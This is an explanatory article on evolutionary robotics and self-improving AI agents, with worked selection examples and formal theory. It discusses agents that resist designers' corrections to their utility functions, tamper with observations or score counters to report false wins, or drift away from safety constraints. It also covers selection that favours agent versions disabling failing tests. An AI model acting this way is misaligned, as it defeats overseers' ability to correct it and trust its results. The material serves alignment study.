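# Evolutionary robotics and self-improving AI software, and whether evolved systems keep their goals and their usefulness

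## How selection changes robots and programs

Evolutionary robotics is a branch of artificial intelligence in which researchers produce robots, or their control software, by repeated variation and selection instead of designing them part by part. They choose how to describe a robot and how to score it. A computer then generates many descriptions, tests each one, usually in simulation, discards the poor ones and makes altered copies of the good ones. This kind of search, called an evolutionary algorithm, works on anything a computer can copy, alter and score, so researchers have also applied it to computer programs. More recently they have applied it to AI agents, which are programs that use a foundation model (a large pretrained model, such as a language model) to carry out tasks in many steps. Some agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrite their own code.

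A run can go through thousands of versions, too many for anyone to inspect individually. Designers therefore need to know whether the abilities they valued in an early version, and the limits they placed on it, will remain in a late one. That depends a good deal on how the search works.

### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm begins with a population of candidate solutions. Each has a genome, a string of characters that encodes the features that can vary. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes a typical arrangement in which the genome sets the strengths of the connections in an artificial neural network. The robot's sensors feed the network's input neurons, and the output neurons control the motors. Changing the genome therefore changes the network and usually the robot's behaviour. In *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but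 Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, eight bits encode the strength of each connection, which allows 256 values between −5 and +5.

Each robot then runs for a while, and an evaluator, which may be a program, a benchmark, another model or a person, gives the run a numerical score. The score is the candidate's fitness, and the rule behind it is the fitness function. Selection picks parents, favouring those with high fitness. Mutation changes characters of a parent's genome at random, and recombination (also called crossover) joins part of one parent's genome to part of another's. Finally, replacement determines which old and new candidates make up the next population. One pass through these steps is a generation, and a candidate's lineage is its chain of ancestors. Some algorithms also keep an archive of earlier variants to breed from later, so that a design that scores badly now is not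 lost.

### One generation by hand

This example uses invented genomes and scores for four controllers of a small wheeled robot. The fitness function counts the metres the robot covers in a minute without touching a wall. Each genome has eight bits, four for each of two connection weights. The selection rule is real, and *Using Artificial Intelligence Models in System Identification* (2013) credits it to the computer scientist John Holland. A candidate's chance of selection is its fitness divided by the population's total fitness, or p_i = f_i / (f_1 + … + f_N). The total here is 10.

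| Controller | Genome | Fitness | Chance per draw | Expected copies in four draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0001 0110 | 1 | 10% | 0.4 |
| B | 0100 0011 | 2 | 20% | 0.8 |
| C | 0110 1100 | 3 | 30% | 1.2 |
| D | 1011 1001 | 4 | 40% | 1.6 |

Programmers call this rule roulette-wheel selection. *Genetic Algorithms and Experimental Discrimination of SUSY Models* describes it as a needle spinning over a pie chart, with one slice per candidate and one spin per place in the breeding pool. A candidate of average fitness (2.5 here) would be chosen once on average. Luck still matters in a population this small. D has a 13 percent chance of being missed by all four spins, and A has a 34 percent chance of being chosen at least once.

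If the spins select D, C, D and B, the average fitness of these parents is 3.25, compared with 2.5 for the whole population. The algorithm pairs D with C and cuts both genomes after the fourth bit, which yields the children 1011 1100 and 0110 1001. It then pairs D with B and cuts after the sixth bit, which yields 1011 1011 and 0100 0001. Mutation then flips the fourth bit of the second child, changing 0110 to 0111. If the sixteen possible values of a weight are evenly spaced from −5 to +5, this flip moves the weight from −1.0 to about −0.3. Flipping the first bit instead would have moved it to about +4.3, so equally likely mutations can change a weight by very different amounts.

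Suppose the four children score 5, 2, 3 and 1. Their average is 2.75, half a point below their parents' average, because most random changes to a working controller make it worse. But one child scores higher than any earlier controller. If the children replace the whole old population, D is lost even though it was second best of the eight. Many algorithms prevent this through elitism, which means carrying the best candidates over unchanged. With D in place of the weakest child, the population scores 5, 2, 3 and 4, an average of 3.5.

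Experiments differ in size and in the rules they use. In *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, each of 20 parents produces one mutated offspring per generation, which replaces the worst parent only if it scores better. The researchers ran this for 2,000 generations and repeated each experiment ten times. *Environmental Regulation Using Plasticoding for the Evolution of Robots* uses 100 parents and 100 offspring over 200 generations, or 20,000 fitness evaluations per run. Recombination and mutation each have an 80 percent probability. The experimenters made 20 runs for each way of encoding the robots.

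Roulette-wheel selection is sensitive to the size of the scores as well as their ranking. If 100 is added to every score in the example, the four chances become 24.6, 24.9, 25.1 and 25.4 percent, so selection almost stops even though the ranking is unchanged. A single very high score causes the opposite problem. A controller with a fitness of 100 among others with 1, 2 and 3 would take 94 percent of the draws, and the population would soon consist of its near-copies. One remedy in *Using Artificial Intelligence Models in System Identification* is to subtract the worst recent score from all the others. The robots in *Environmental Regulation Using Plasticoding for the Evolution of Robots* compete in binary tournaments instead, where the algorithm draws two candidates and keeps the better one. If the same candidate can be drawn twice, the chances for A to D are 6.25, 18.75, 31.25 and 43.75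 percent, and adding a constant to every score does not change them.

A program can draw candidates with the same fixed probabilities in several ways. *Roulette-wheel selection via stochastic acceptance* (2011) describes a method that picks a candidate uniformly at random and accepts it with a probability equal to its fitness divided by the highest fitness in the population, repeating until it accepts one. For A to D, the acceptance chances are 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. A selection takes 1.6 attempts on average, and the final odds are still 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent.

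### What selection can change

The genome in this example was a set of connection weights, but the same loop would work on other material. Researchers have evolved the bodies of robots as well as their controllers. In *Environmental Regulation Using Plasticoding for the Evolution of Robots*, a genome develops into a body of at most 15 modules, and the robot develops again at the start of each simulated season. In genetic programming, the genome is a program written as a tree of expressions, and recombination swaps a branch of one program for a branch of another.

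An AI agent has more parts that can be changed. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights of the foundation model and Σ is everything around it: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They call Σ a scaffold, but this account uses another common name, the harness. Changes to the harness are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. Prompts were an early target. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, mentions two systems that evolve prompts, Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt. It also mentions AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and arrived at some core ideas of machine learning.

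Weights can vary through further training, through the merging of two models, or through adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a larger model. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for adapters, merges, prompts, memories, tools and reward models. A reward function is the score a system learns from during its own training, while a fitness function determines which systems get copied. If the reward function is part of the genome, selection can change what later systems learn to pursue, even when the fitness function stays the same.

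Variation can also be directed. A language model can read a failed run and propose a specific repair instead of flipping a random bit. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* lists directed variation among the ways AI could evolve faster than organisms, along with the inheritance of traits acquired during use. The procedure that proposes the repairs can itself be changed, an idea that predates language models.

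### History

Alan Turing proposed a form of genetic search in 1948, but his paper went unpublished for twenty years and had little influence. The field had several independent origins. In 1962 Lawrence Fogel began work in the United States on evolutionary programming. He mutated finite-state machines (simple devices that move between a fixed number of states) and kept those that made the best predictions. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced evolution strategies in Germany in 1964 and applied them to fluid dynamics, at first using dice to generate random changes. Holland developed genetic algorithms in the 1960s and 1970s, using large populations of bit strings and recombination, mainly to study adaptation itself. In the early 1990s John Koza and others established genetic programming. Evolutionary robotics dates from the same years, when Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada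 in Lausanne and a group at the University of Sussex evolved controllers for physical robots, and Karl Sims evolved the bodies of simulated creatures. Around 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack built the first evolved robot bodies with a 3D printer.

The idea of a self-improving machine developed separately from work on artificial evolution. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", but Ren and colleagues point out that he offered no algorithm for one. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO treated its own rules of thumb as data it could edit and test. Jürgen Schmidhuber combined self-improvement with evolution in 1987, in a scheme that evolves the learning procedure as well as the solutions it finds.

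### Three cases of improvement

People use "self-improving" for systems that differ in what makes the changes and in whether the thing making them also improves. In the wheeled robot's case, an outside program improves the controllers. Controller D has no part in producing its offspring. The outside program does the selecting, cutting and flipping, and it is unchanged after a thousand generations.

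Self-modification means that a system changes its own code, harness, weights or goals. Ren and colleagues define their version of it by an update rule, which in slightly shortened form reads

A_{t+1} = U(A_1, …, A_t; E_t),

where A_t is the agent at step t, E_t is the signal that the agent generates by running on some tasks, and U is the operation that turns the signal into a lasting change. The signal may be a record of successes and failures, a critique or a proposed edit. The change has to last: notes that vanish at the end of a task do not count. An agent may edit its harness directly, or it may produce experience from which a separate training procedure updates the weights. Agents that keep such changes from one task to the next are self-evolving agents.

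Self-improvement is recursive when a modification also makes the system better at producing later improvements. If a coding agent adds a search tool to its harness and then solves more of its users' problems, that is self-modification with a gain. The gain is recursive if the tool also helps the agent find faults in its own code, so that the next round of changes is better than it would otherwise have been. A rising score isn't enough to show that a gain is recursive, because a system whose ability to make improvements stays fixed could still add two points per round. A fairer test is to give the first and tenth versions of the agent the same program to improve, with the same budget, and compare the results.

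EURISKO shows why the distinction matters. It modified itself, but Schmidhuber objected in 1987 that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey that has not yet passed peer review, distinguishes between gains on tasks, retention of abilities and improvement of the update procedure. On this reading of the evidence, systems retain useful changes and, in limited settings, have become better at producing the next ones. Unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement remains unproven.

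### Two ways to keep value

A system may "maintain its value" in two senses. Its later versions may pursue the goals and respect the constraints of earlier ones (goal preservation), or its gains may persist on later tasks and on tasks not used for selection (retained performance). For a simple controller, "goal" means the outcome its behaviour reliably produces, without implying that it wants anything.

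A hypothetical warehouse robot carries 20 crates an hour and stops whenever a person comes within two metres. Its owners evolve the controller for a hundred generations in one building, with crates per hour as the fitness function. The evolved robot might carry 35 crates an hour, even in new buildings, but stop only when a person is half a metre away. Another possibility is that it keeps its goal and its two-metre stopping distance, but its improved performance depends on the aisle widths of the test building. It then carries 35 crates an hour in that building and only 12 in a new one.

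The selection formula explains the first outcome. Suppose that one controller keeps the two-metre rule and carries 20 crates, while a mutant ignores it and carries 25 because it stops less often. Their chances of being selected are 20/45 and 25/45, or about 44 and 56 percent, and the mutant's advantage recurs in every generation. The rule can disappear without anyone choosing to drop it, because the fitness function has no term for it and robots that obey it carry fewer crates. A constraint that doesn't reduce fitness can also decay, but more slowly, because mutations that damage it carry no penalty. Gradual change of this kind in a system's goals or constraints is called value drift. Objective hacking is a different fault, in which a system raises its measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It can appear in a single generation. For example, a robot could earn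 credit for 35 crates by lifting the same crate past the counter 35 times.

The two senses also require different tests. An engineer can test retained performance by taking the robot to an unfamiliar building and counting the crates it moves. To test goal preservation, the engineer has to find situations in which the constraint and the score conflict, which may be rare in ordinary warehouse work.

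### Breeders and ecosystems

In the work described so far, a person has chosen the fitness function and a program under that person's control has done the copying. Evolution requires neither. *The Selfish Machine* lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and those traits affect how well they survive and reproduce. In an April 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished two scenarios by how much control people have. According to the abstract, quoted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction in a breeder scenario. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, systems persist and spread by their own success, and control erodes.

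Selection without a score is easy to set up in a small simulation. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) places small neural networks in the cells of a one-dimensional grid. One version of their world is based on CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. A network that fails to survive leaves the grid, and those that live longer have more chances to copy themselves, with random noise as mutation. The networks receive no reward and are not ranked. Selection therefore works as it would in an ecosystem scenario, except that the experimenters wrote the rules of the world and could switch it off.

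Most current evolution of prompts and agents fits the breeder scenario, as The Brighter Side of News observes, because developers, benchmarks and test environments shape it. Rana and Singh suggest checking whether an agent system can create copies or new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories, code or policies persist in a form that successors inherit, whether something varies them, whether some pressure such as user engagement or market performance selects among them, and whether the system can access an outside environment such as the web or cloud computers. The boundary between the scenarios is therefore not sharp, since a company may control every copy of its agent and still let customers' habits decide which version survives. Müller and colleagues and the philosopher Maarten Boudry disagree about how near the ecosystem scenario is. Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is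 Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions. Under roulette-wheel selection, for example, a parent's expected fitness equals the population's average fitness plus the variance divided by the average. For A to D, that is 2.5 + 1.25/2.5 = 3. The result holds for any population with positive fitness scores, including robots and prompts, as long as selection follows this rule. No derivation can show whether a company chooses among versions of an agent in a similar way.

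Researchers need experiments to establish causes. They can run the same evolution twenty times, then twenty more with only the fitness function changed. For self-improving agents, Wen looks for independent tests, controls on computing resources, checks on transfer to other tasks, and evaluation over many rounds. An experiment's built-in assumptions limit its conclusions. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, robot experiments cannot address some early steps in the history of life, such as the joining of independent replicators into chromosomes and the change from RNA to DNA, because the experimenters design the replicator by hand. For the same reason, an experiment in which researchers supplied the copying routine cannot show that an agent would begin to copy itself unaided.

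Experiments and tests of safeguards can also miss rare failures. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which limits the search for rare catastrophic faults, so even controlled breeding can go wrong. Simple arithmetic supports the concern. A fault that appears in 17 percent of trials would stay hidden through 16 independent trials about one time in twenty, and one that appears once in 10,000 trials would stay hidden through 1,000 trials about nine times out of ten.

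One well-documented case report, such as an engineer's account of a program that met its test in an unintended way, can prove that an outcome is possible. Case reports do not show how often it happens, because people write up the striking runs and seldom count the dull ones. Observing systems in use can show frequencies, and it covers real customers and real competition, which are hard to imitate in a laboratory. But a deployed agent may get a new foundation model, a new harness and new users in the same month. If its error rate then falls, an engineer cannot tell from the record alone which of the three changes was responsible, or whether the users simply brought easier work.

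## Theory of agents that choose their own changes

The warehouse robot lost its two-metre rule because the outside program that selected its controllers counted only crates. An agent that chooses its own changes might keep such a rule. Before accepting a change, it could predict how it would behave afterwards and reject the change if the result looked worse by its present goals. Several researchers have argued that a capable agent would do this without being told to, but others have found conditions under which the argument fails.

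### The goal-protection argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes tendencies, which he calls "drives", that he expects in advanced AI of any design unless designers explicitly counteract them. One of these drives leads almost all self-improving systems to protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers.

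Suppose that an agent with utility function u could replace it with another function, v. The agent predicts what it would do afterwards in each case and scores both futures by u, because u is the function it has when it decides. A successor with v would look for actions that score well by v, and these would usually score worse by u than the actions of a successor that kept u, unless the two goals happen to overlap. The agent therefore keeps u. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, summarizes this as "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". It gives the example of a book-loving agent that somehow acquires the goal of burning books and would then work against everything it had previously tried to achieve.

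The argument works only if the agent's goals are stable enough for one ranking of outcomes to govern the whole decision, and the agent knows what those goals are. Omohundro accepts that designers may bury a system's goals in an algorithm, but he expects a system that can model the effects of its actions to make those goals explicit before it changes itself, so that later versions will serve them too. The agent must also correctly predict how a change will affect its successor, including any side effects, since a rewrite meant to speed up planning could alter the goals by accident.

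Omohundro mentions three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function is physically stored. A very large function may take up more storage than its rarely used parts justify. Someone could also write a function that rewards the agent for holding a different one, though he considers this odd. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more plausible. An agent under threat may gain by changing its utility function to value revenge, even at a loss to itself, and showing the new function to its opponents, who then have a reason to leave it alone. The change of goal itself affects what others do, so adopting the new function v can satisfy the original function u better than keeping u would.

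Bill Hibbard proved part of the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases expected value, as measured by its current utility function. He shows that such an agent will not choose to change that function or the rate at which it discounts future rewards.

A proof like this covers only what is in the utility function. If the warehouse robot were a perfect agent of this type and its utility function counted only crates, it would preserve that function and delete the two-metre rule. The owners would have to include the stopping distance in the utility function for the proof to cover it.

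### Three kinds of agent

Omohundro assumes that the agent will judge the future by its present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when an agent's design doesn't guarantee this. It defines three agents that differ in how they calculate the value of a change.

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep choosing actions the same way even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that a modified successor will act differently.

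Suppose an agent that sorts parcels will earn 10 units under its present goal if it keeps working. It could instead rewrite the goal so that doing nothing earns 100 units. It would then do nothing, which is worth 0 under the original goal.

| Agent | Value it assigns to keeping the goal | Value it assigns to rewriting it | Choice | Result by the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Rewrites | 0 |
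| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either | 10 or 0 |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keeps | 10 |

The hedonistic agent counts the 100 units because it will have the new goal by the time they arrive. The ignorant agent expects to go on sorting parcels after the rewrite, so it values both options equally. If it chooses by coin toss, it will average 5 units by the original goal, although it expected 10. Hibbard's agent would keep its goal even with this wrong forecast, because his rule requires a strict gain. The realistic agent foresees the idleness and assigns it no value.

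These figures also fit the formal model, which limits utility to between 0 and 1 per step and discounts later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and 0.1 at every step adds up to 10. The only difference is that a rewrite in the model takes effect one step later, so the realistic agent would value it at 0.1 instead of 0.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can type a command in place of a move to make its utility function return 1 whatever happens. They prove that always making this change is optimal for a hedonistic agent. For a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy, they prove that every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Choosing a successor is one of the agent's actions, so a version that chooses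 optimally can't choose a successor that would do worse when a better option is available. The same reasoning then applies to the successor. Unlike Hibbard's result, this one holds however the agent breaks ties.

The realistic agent keeps its original utility function, which is valuable only if that function was a good one. If the designers made a mistake in the function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist. The agent may also remove its own habit of trying unfamiliar actions, since exploration usually lowers expected utility by its current estimates.

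### Keeping the goal and changing the evidence

Even a realistic agent can keep its utility function and still become useless. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, describes an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between an agent and the world. The agent can program the box to alter its own observations. Ring and Orseau calculate that a reward-seeking agent will set the box to report the maximum reward forever once its estimate of the probability that such a box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. Here r is the average reward the agent expects without the box, as a fraction of the maximum. For an agent that expects half the maximum reward, the threshold is two thirds. For one that expects nine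 tenths, it is about 91 percent, because that agent has less to gain from the box.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations will also use the box. So will an agent that tries to predict its observations, because it can use the box to make them predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge, however, learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself, so the best version of this agent avoids using the box constantly.

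In the next version of the model, the environment can rewrite the agent's program. In a simple case where the only possible replacement is a program that earns nothing, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive. The box already gives it the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only if its code is changed. The agent preserves its goal perfectly but does nothing useful for its designers, which makes this a case of objective hacking without value drift.

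Omohundro's remedy is to define utility by what happens in the world. If a chess robot's utility is the number in an internal register of games won, a subprogram that increases the number will raise its utility without the robot winning any games. Defining utility as winning games would be safer, but the robot still has to learn from its sensors whether it has won, and somebody has to define winning in terms the robot can compute. Such a definition would be much harder to write for "carry crates without endangering anyone" than for chess.

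### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for an agent that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. According to *Gödel Machines*, the initial software contains a program that searches systematically for proofs, along with axioms describing the hardware, the utility function and all of the initial code. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) adds that the axioms include whatever is known about the environment, even if that knowledge is only probabilistic. The search program pairs each proposed rewrite with a candidate proof that the rewrite will increase utility. If the proof is valid, the machine carries out the rewrite. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the search program.

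The machine must prove that switching to the new code now is better than keeping the old code and continuing to search for a different rewrite. Suppose that one rewrite would add 5 units of utility, but the axioms imply that another hour of searching would lose 1 unit and find a rewrite that adds 9. The machine can't prove that it should accept the first rewrite, because waiting would add a net 8. This is why Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal. An evolutionary algorithm doesn't have to meet this requirement, and it often settles on a design that is merely better than its neighbours.

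"Optimal" here means optimal by the machine's own utility function and axioms. A Gödel machine that counts crates will make the best provable rewrites for counting crates. If an axiom about the warehouse is false, the machine may correctly derive that a harmful rewrite is useful. The machine can change its utility function, but only after proving that the change is useful by the current one, which is the goal-protection argument again.

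Suitable proofs are hard to find outside small, fully described problems. A programmer can prove that one sorting routine gives the same output as another in fewer steps. But if an agent is considering a new line in its prompt that tells it to check its work twice, the line's benefit depends on how a foundation model with billions of weights responds to it and on what users will ask for next month. Nobody has axioms from which to derive either. Kurt Gödel also showed in 1931 that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system.

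Schmidhuber acknowledges part of this limitation by restricting his claims about removing slowdowns to cases where the benefit can be proved. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. That is true, but engineers often find useful changes without proof, by trying them out. Recent self-modifying coding agents also try out changes, using benchmark tests, and so give up the guarantee that a proof would provide.

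### Trusting a successor

Even with plenty of computing time and true axioms, a proof-based agent may also be unable to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the general problem, in which agents create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn. The first agent needs some reason to trust that its goals will last through the whole series.

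*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent very similar to a Gödel machine. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof, in a formal system T, that the alternative has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof is invalid.

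Suppose the suggestion is to become a successor of the same design. The successor will also act only on proofs, so the agent would like to conclude that whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its default. To reach that conclusion in T, the agent needs the principle that anything the successor can prove is true. If the successor also uses T, the agent needs T to prove that whatever T proves is true.

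Löb's theorem prevents an agent that reasons in a consistent formal system T from proving that everything T proves is true. By the theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true" for a statement S, then T also proves S. Take S to be "0 = 1". A consistent T can't prove that 0 = 1, so it can't prove that its own proof of 0 = 1 would be reliable. Adding an axiom that all of T's proofs are reliable, including those that use the new axiom, makes T inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove that any action is good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call this problem the Löbian obstacle. It prevents the agent from approving changes that any programmer would consider obviously safe.

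Too much trust causes the opposite failure. In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent's only goal is that somebody press a certain button at some time. The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next version will either press it or have a proof that a still later version will. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. Every later version reasons identically, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses the standard axioms of set theory avoids the paradox because it can't trust its successor and has to press the button itself.

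One partial solution gives each successor a weaker formal system. The system T1 consists of the standard axioms, T0, plus the principle that T0's proofs are reliable; T2 adds the same principle for T1, and so on. An agent that starts with T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, but after seven rewrites it reaches T0 and can't justify another in this way. A second approach avoids this limit with an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which includes the principle that the next one's proofs are reliable, but only for statements of a restricted form. An example is "at every time t, the agent has not yet destroyed the world", which a computer could check for any particular t. Fallenstein and Soares adapt this approach to agents that add up discounted utility over time.

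They also report that Paul Christiano and colleagues tried replacing proofs with probabilities, and that the resulting system had almost the same procrastination problem. The problem therefore isn't confined to formal logic. It may matter less if designers prevent the agent from changing part of the system. A reader's comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about this research, suggests that a fixed "meta level" could make good behaviour easier to establish. Such an agent would never have to approve a replacement for the component that approves changes, but it also couldn't improve that component.

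### Changes that make later learning harder

An agent can keep its goals and still lose performance. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes the utility-learning tension, a conflict in which a change that raises an agent's utility on the evidence it has can damage its ability to learn from new evidence.

The main example is an agent that learns to sort numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by fitting a polynomial, whose sign at each point gives the predicted class. The agent may increase the polynomial's degree by one whenever this raises its utility. Suppose coin tosses determined the classes of its 20 examples. With a degree of 19, the agent can match all 20, since a polynomial of degree 19 can take any chosen values at 20 different points. Each increase seems to be an improvement, but the final polynomial is useless for predicting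 the next toss.

The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of predictors can classify in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues take the VC dimension of all the predictors the agent could reach through its own changes. They prove that the agent can reliably learn from a finite sample, whatever process generates the data, if and only if this dimension is finite. The result also covers changes to an agent's memory or tools if they expand what it can represent, which switching to a different training procedure over the same predictors does not do.

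One proposal is to accept a change only if the new version stays within a family of limited flexibility chosen in advance and does better on separate validation data by a sufficient margin. If measured error rates may be wrong by up to 3 percentage points and the designers want a real improvement of at least 2, the margin must be 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 points. Each accepted change then lowers the real error rate by at least 2 points, so an agent that starts with 30 percent errors, in a family whose best member makes 10 percent, can accept at most ten changes.

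These tests work only if the agent does not change them. An agent that can edit its own approval rule may gain utility by weakening it, so the rule needs protection, and so does whatever protects it. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, having an outsider enforce it, or requiring every edit to the rule to meet the same limit on flexibility. They do not claim to have solved this regress.

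*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper, applies the idea to human correction. Human feedback is also a learning signal, so it may stop working if an agent changes itself in ways that make it less responsive to new evidence. An agent could become uncorrectable this way without aiming to resist correction. The paper argues that developers should prioritize keeping agents teachable over checking their current behavior.

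The mathematics supports a narrower conclusion. Wang and colleagues guarantee learning even for the worst possible data source, and they acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better than such bounds predict, so a network that exceeds the limit may still learn well in practice. Their strongest negative result, in which the agent keeps accepting changes until the guarantee fails, assumes a utility function that directly rewards flexibility. The theorems also assume that data come independently from an unchanging source, but a deployed agent's actions affect what it sees next.

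### Where the premises fail

Many systems may have no coherent goal to protect, but Omohundro argues that incoherent preferences waste time and energy. In his talk he imagines a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles. Competitors can also exploit such preferences. He expects a self-improving system to remove them before competitors exploit them, provided that removing them doesn't take too many resources.

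This is a reason to expect some pressure towards coherence, but it doesn't determine which goals will result. The traveller can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal puts a different city at the top. The goal-protection argument can't be used to predict which preference will be reversed, because it starts with an agent that already has a single ranking. An AI agent that puts safety above speed under one wording of its prompt and speed above safety under another would face the same problem when it made its goals consistent, and doing so could itself be a large change in its values.

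A more serious objection for long lineages is that an agent may mispredict the effects of its own changes. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification will do to it, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. If each rewrite has an independent 99 percent chance of leaving the goal intact, the chance that the original goal survives 100 rewrites is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. For a 99 percent chance that it survives 1,000 rewrites, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000 per rewrite. The errors would not tend to correct themselves, because a successor whose goal was altered by accident has the same reason to protect that goal as its ancestor had to protect the original.

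Whether goals that change through learning contradict the argument depends largely on how the designers arrange the learning. Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), accepts that an agent won't choose to modify its utility function but notes that the function's definition may include such modifications. Consider a shop's delivery agent that doesn't know whether a customer wants a red lamp or a blue one. If its fixed goal is to deliver whatever the customer wants, and the two colours are equally likely, asking raises its chance of success from 50 to 100 percent, so it has good reason to learn. Suppose instead that its present goal is to deliver a red lamp, and that a message from the customer will replace this with the goal of delivering a blue one. The message threatens the present goal, so a realistic agent would block it if it could. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent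 with this second design will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

The theorems also describe agents that nobody can build. Ring and Orseau do not assume that their agents are computable, and the guarantee for realistic agents begins with a policy that is already optimal. Agents built on foundation models choose actions by running a trained network, and their designers usually can't identify a utility function inside it or show that the agent uses one when it edits its harness. Engineers therefore can't use the results to estimate how often such an agent will accept a change that weakens its constraints. They can use them to decide what to check, such as whether the agent predicts its successor's behaviour and which version's goals it uses to score the prediction. Even a perfect realistic agent controls only the changes it chooses, and selection from outside can still shift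 the goals in its lineage.

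## Theory of populations under selection

An agent that never changes its own goals still belongs to a population of versions, and the rule for copying them may favour versions with other goals. Suppose a company runs several versions of a coding agent. Some refuse unsafe shortcuts, such as disabling a failing test, and the others take them. The company copies versions in proportion to the number of tasks they finish, without checking how they did so. The fitness function therefore doesn't measure refusal, but the proportion of agents that refuse can still change, either because they are copied more or less often than the rest or because copies differ from their parents.

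### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates these two causes:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w·d)/W

Here z is a parent's value for the trait, w is the number of copies the parent leaves, and d is the copies' average value minus the parent's. Z and W are the population averages of z and w, and ΔZ is the change in Z over one generation.

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of w and z, which is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages. It is positive when parents with a high z leave more copies than average, and negative when they leave fewer. The transmission term, E(w·d), is the average of w times d. It measures how far copies depart from their parents, giving more weight to parents with more copies.

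Let z be 1 for an agent that refuses shortcuts and 0 for one that takes them. Half the agents refuse and have a fitness w of 1.0, and the other half have 1.1, so the average fitness W is 1.05. The average of w times z is 0.5, and the product of their averages is 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.525, so the covariance is −0.025. Dividing by W gives −0.0238. If every copy behaves like its parent, the transmission term is zero and the refusing share falls from 50 to 47.6 percent. The ratio of refusing agents to the others falls by a factor of 1.1 every generation, so after twenty generations the refusing share is 1/(1 + 1.1^20), or about 13 percent.

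Copies may also lose the trait. If 1 percent of the refusing agents' copies start taking shortcuts, the transmission term is −0.005/1.05, and the share of refusing agents after one generation is 47.1 percent instead of 47.6 percent.

How fast the percentage of agents that refuse shortcuts falls depends on the size of the advantage and how common shortcuts are at the start. This table gives the percentage that still refuse, assuming perfect copying.

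| Generation | 50% refuse at first, advantage 1.1 | 99% refuse at first, advantage 1.1 | 50% refuse at first, advantage 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 99 | 50 |
| 1 | 47.6 | 98.9 | 49.8 |
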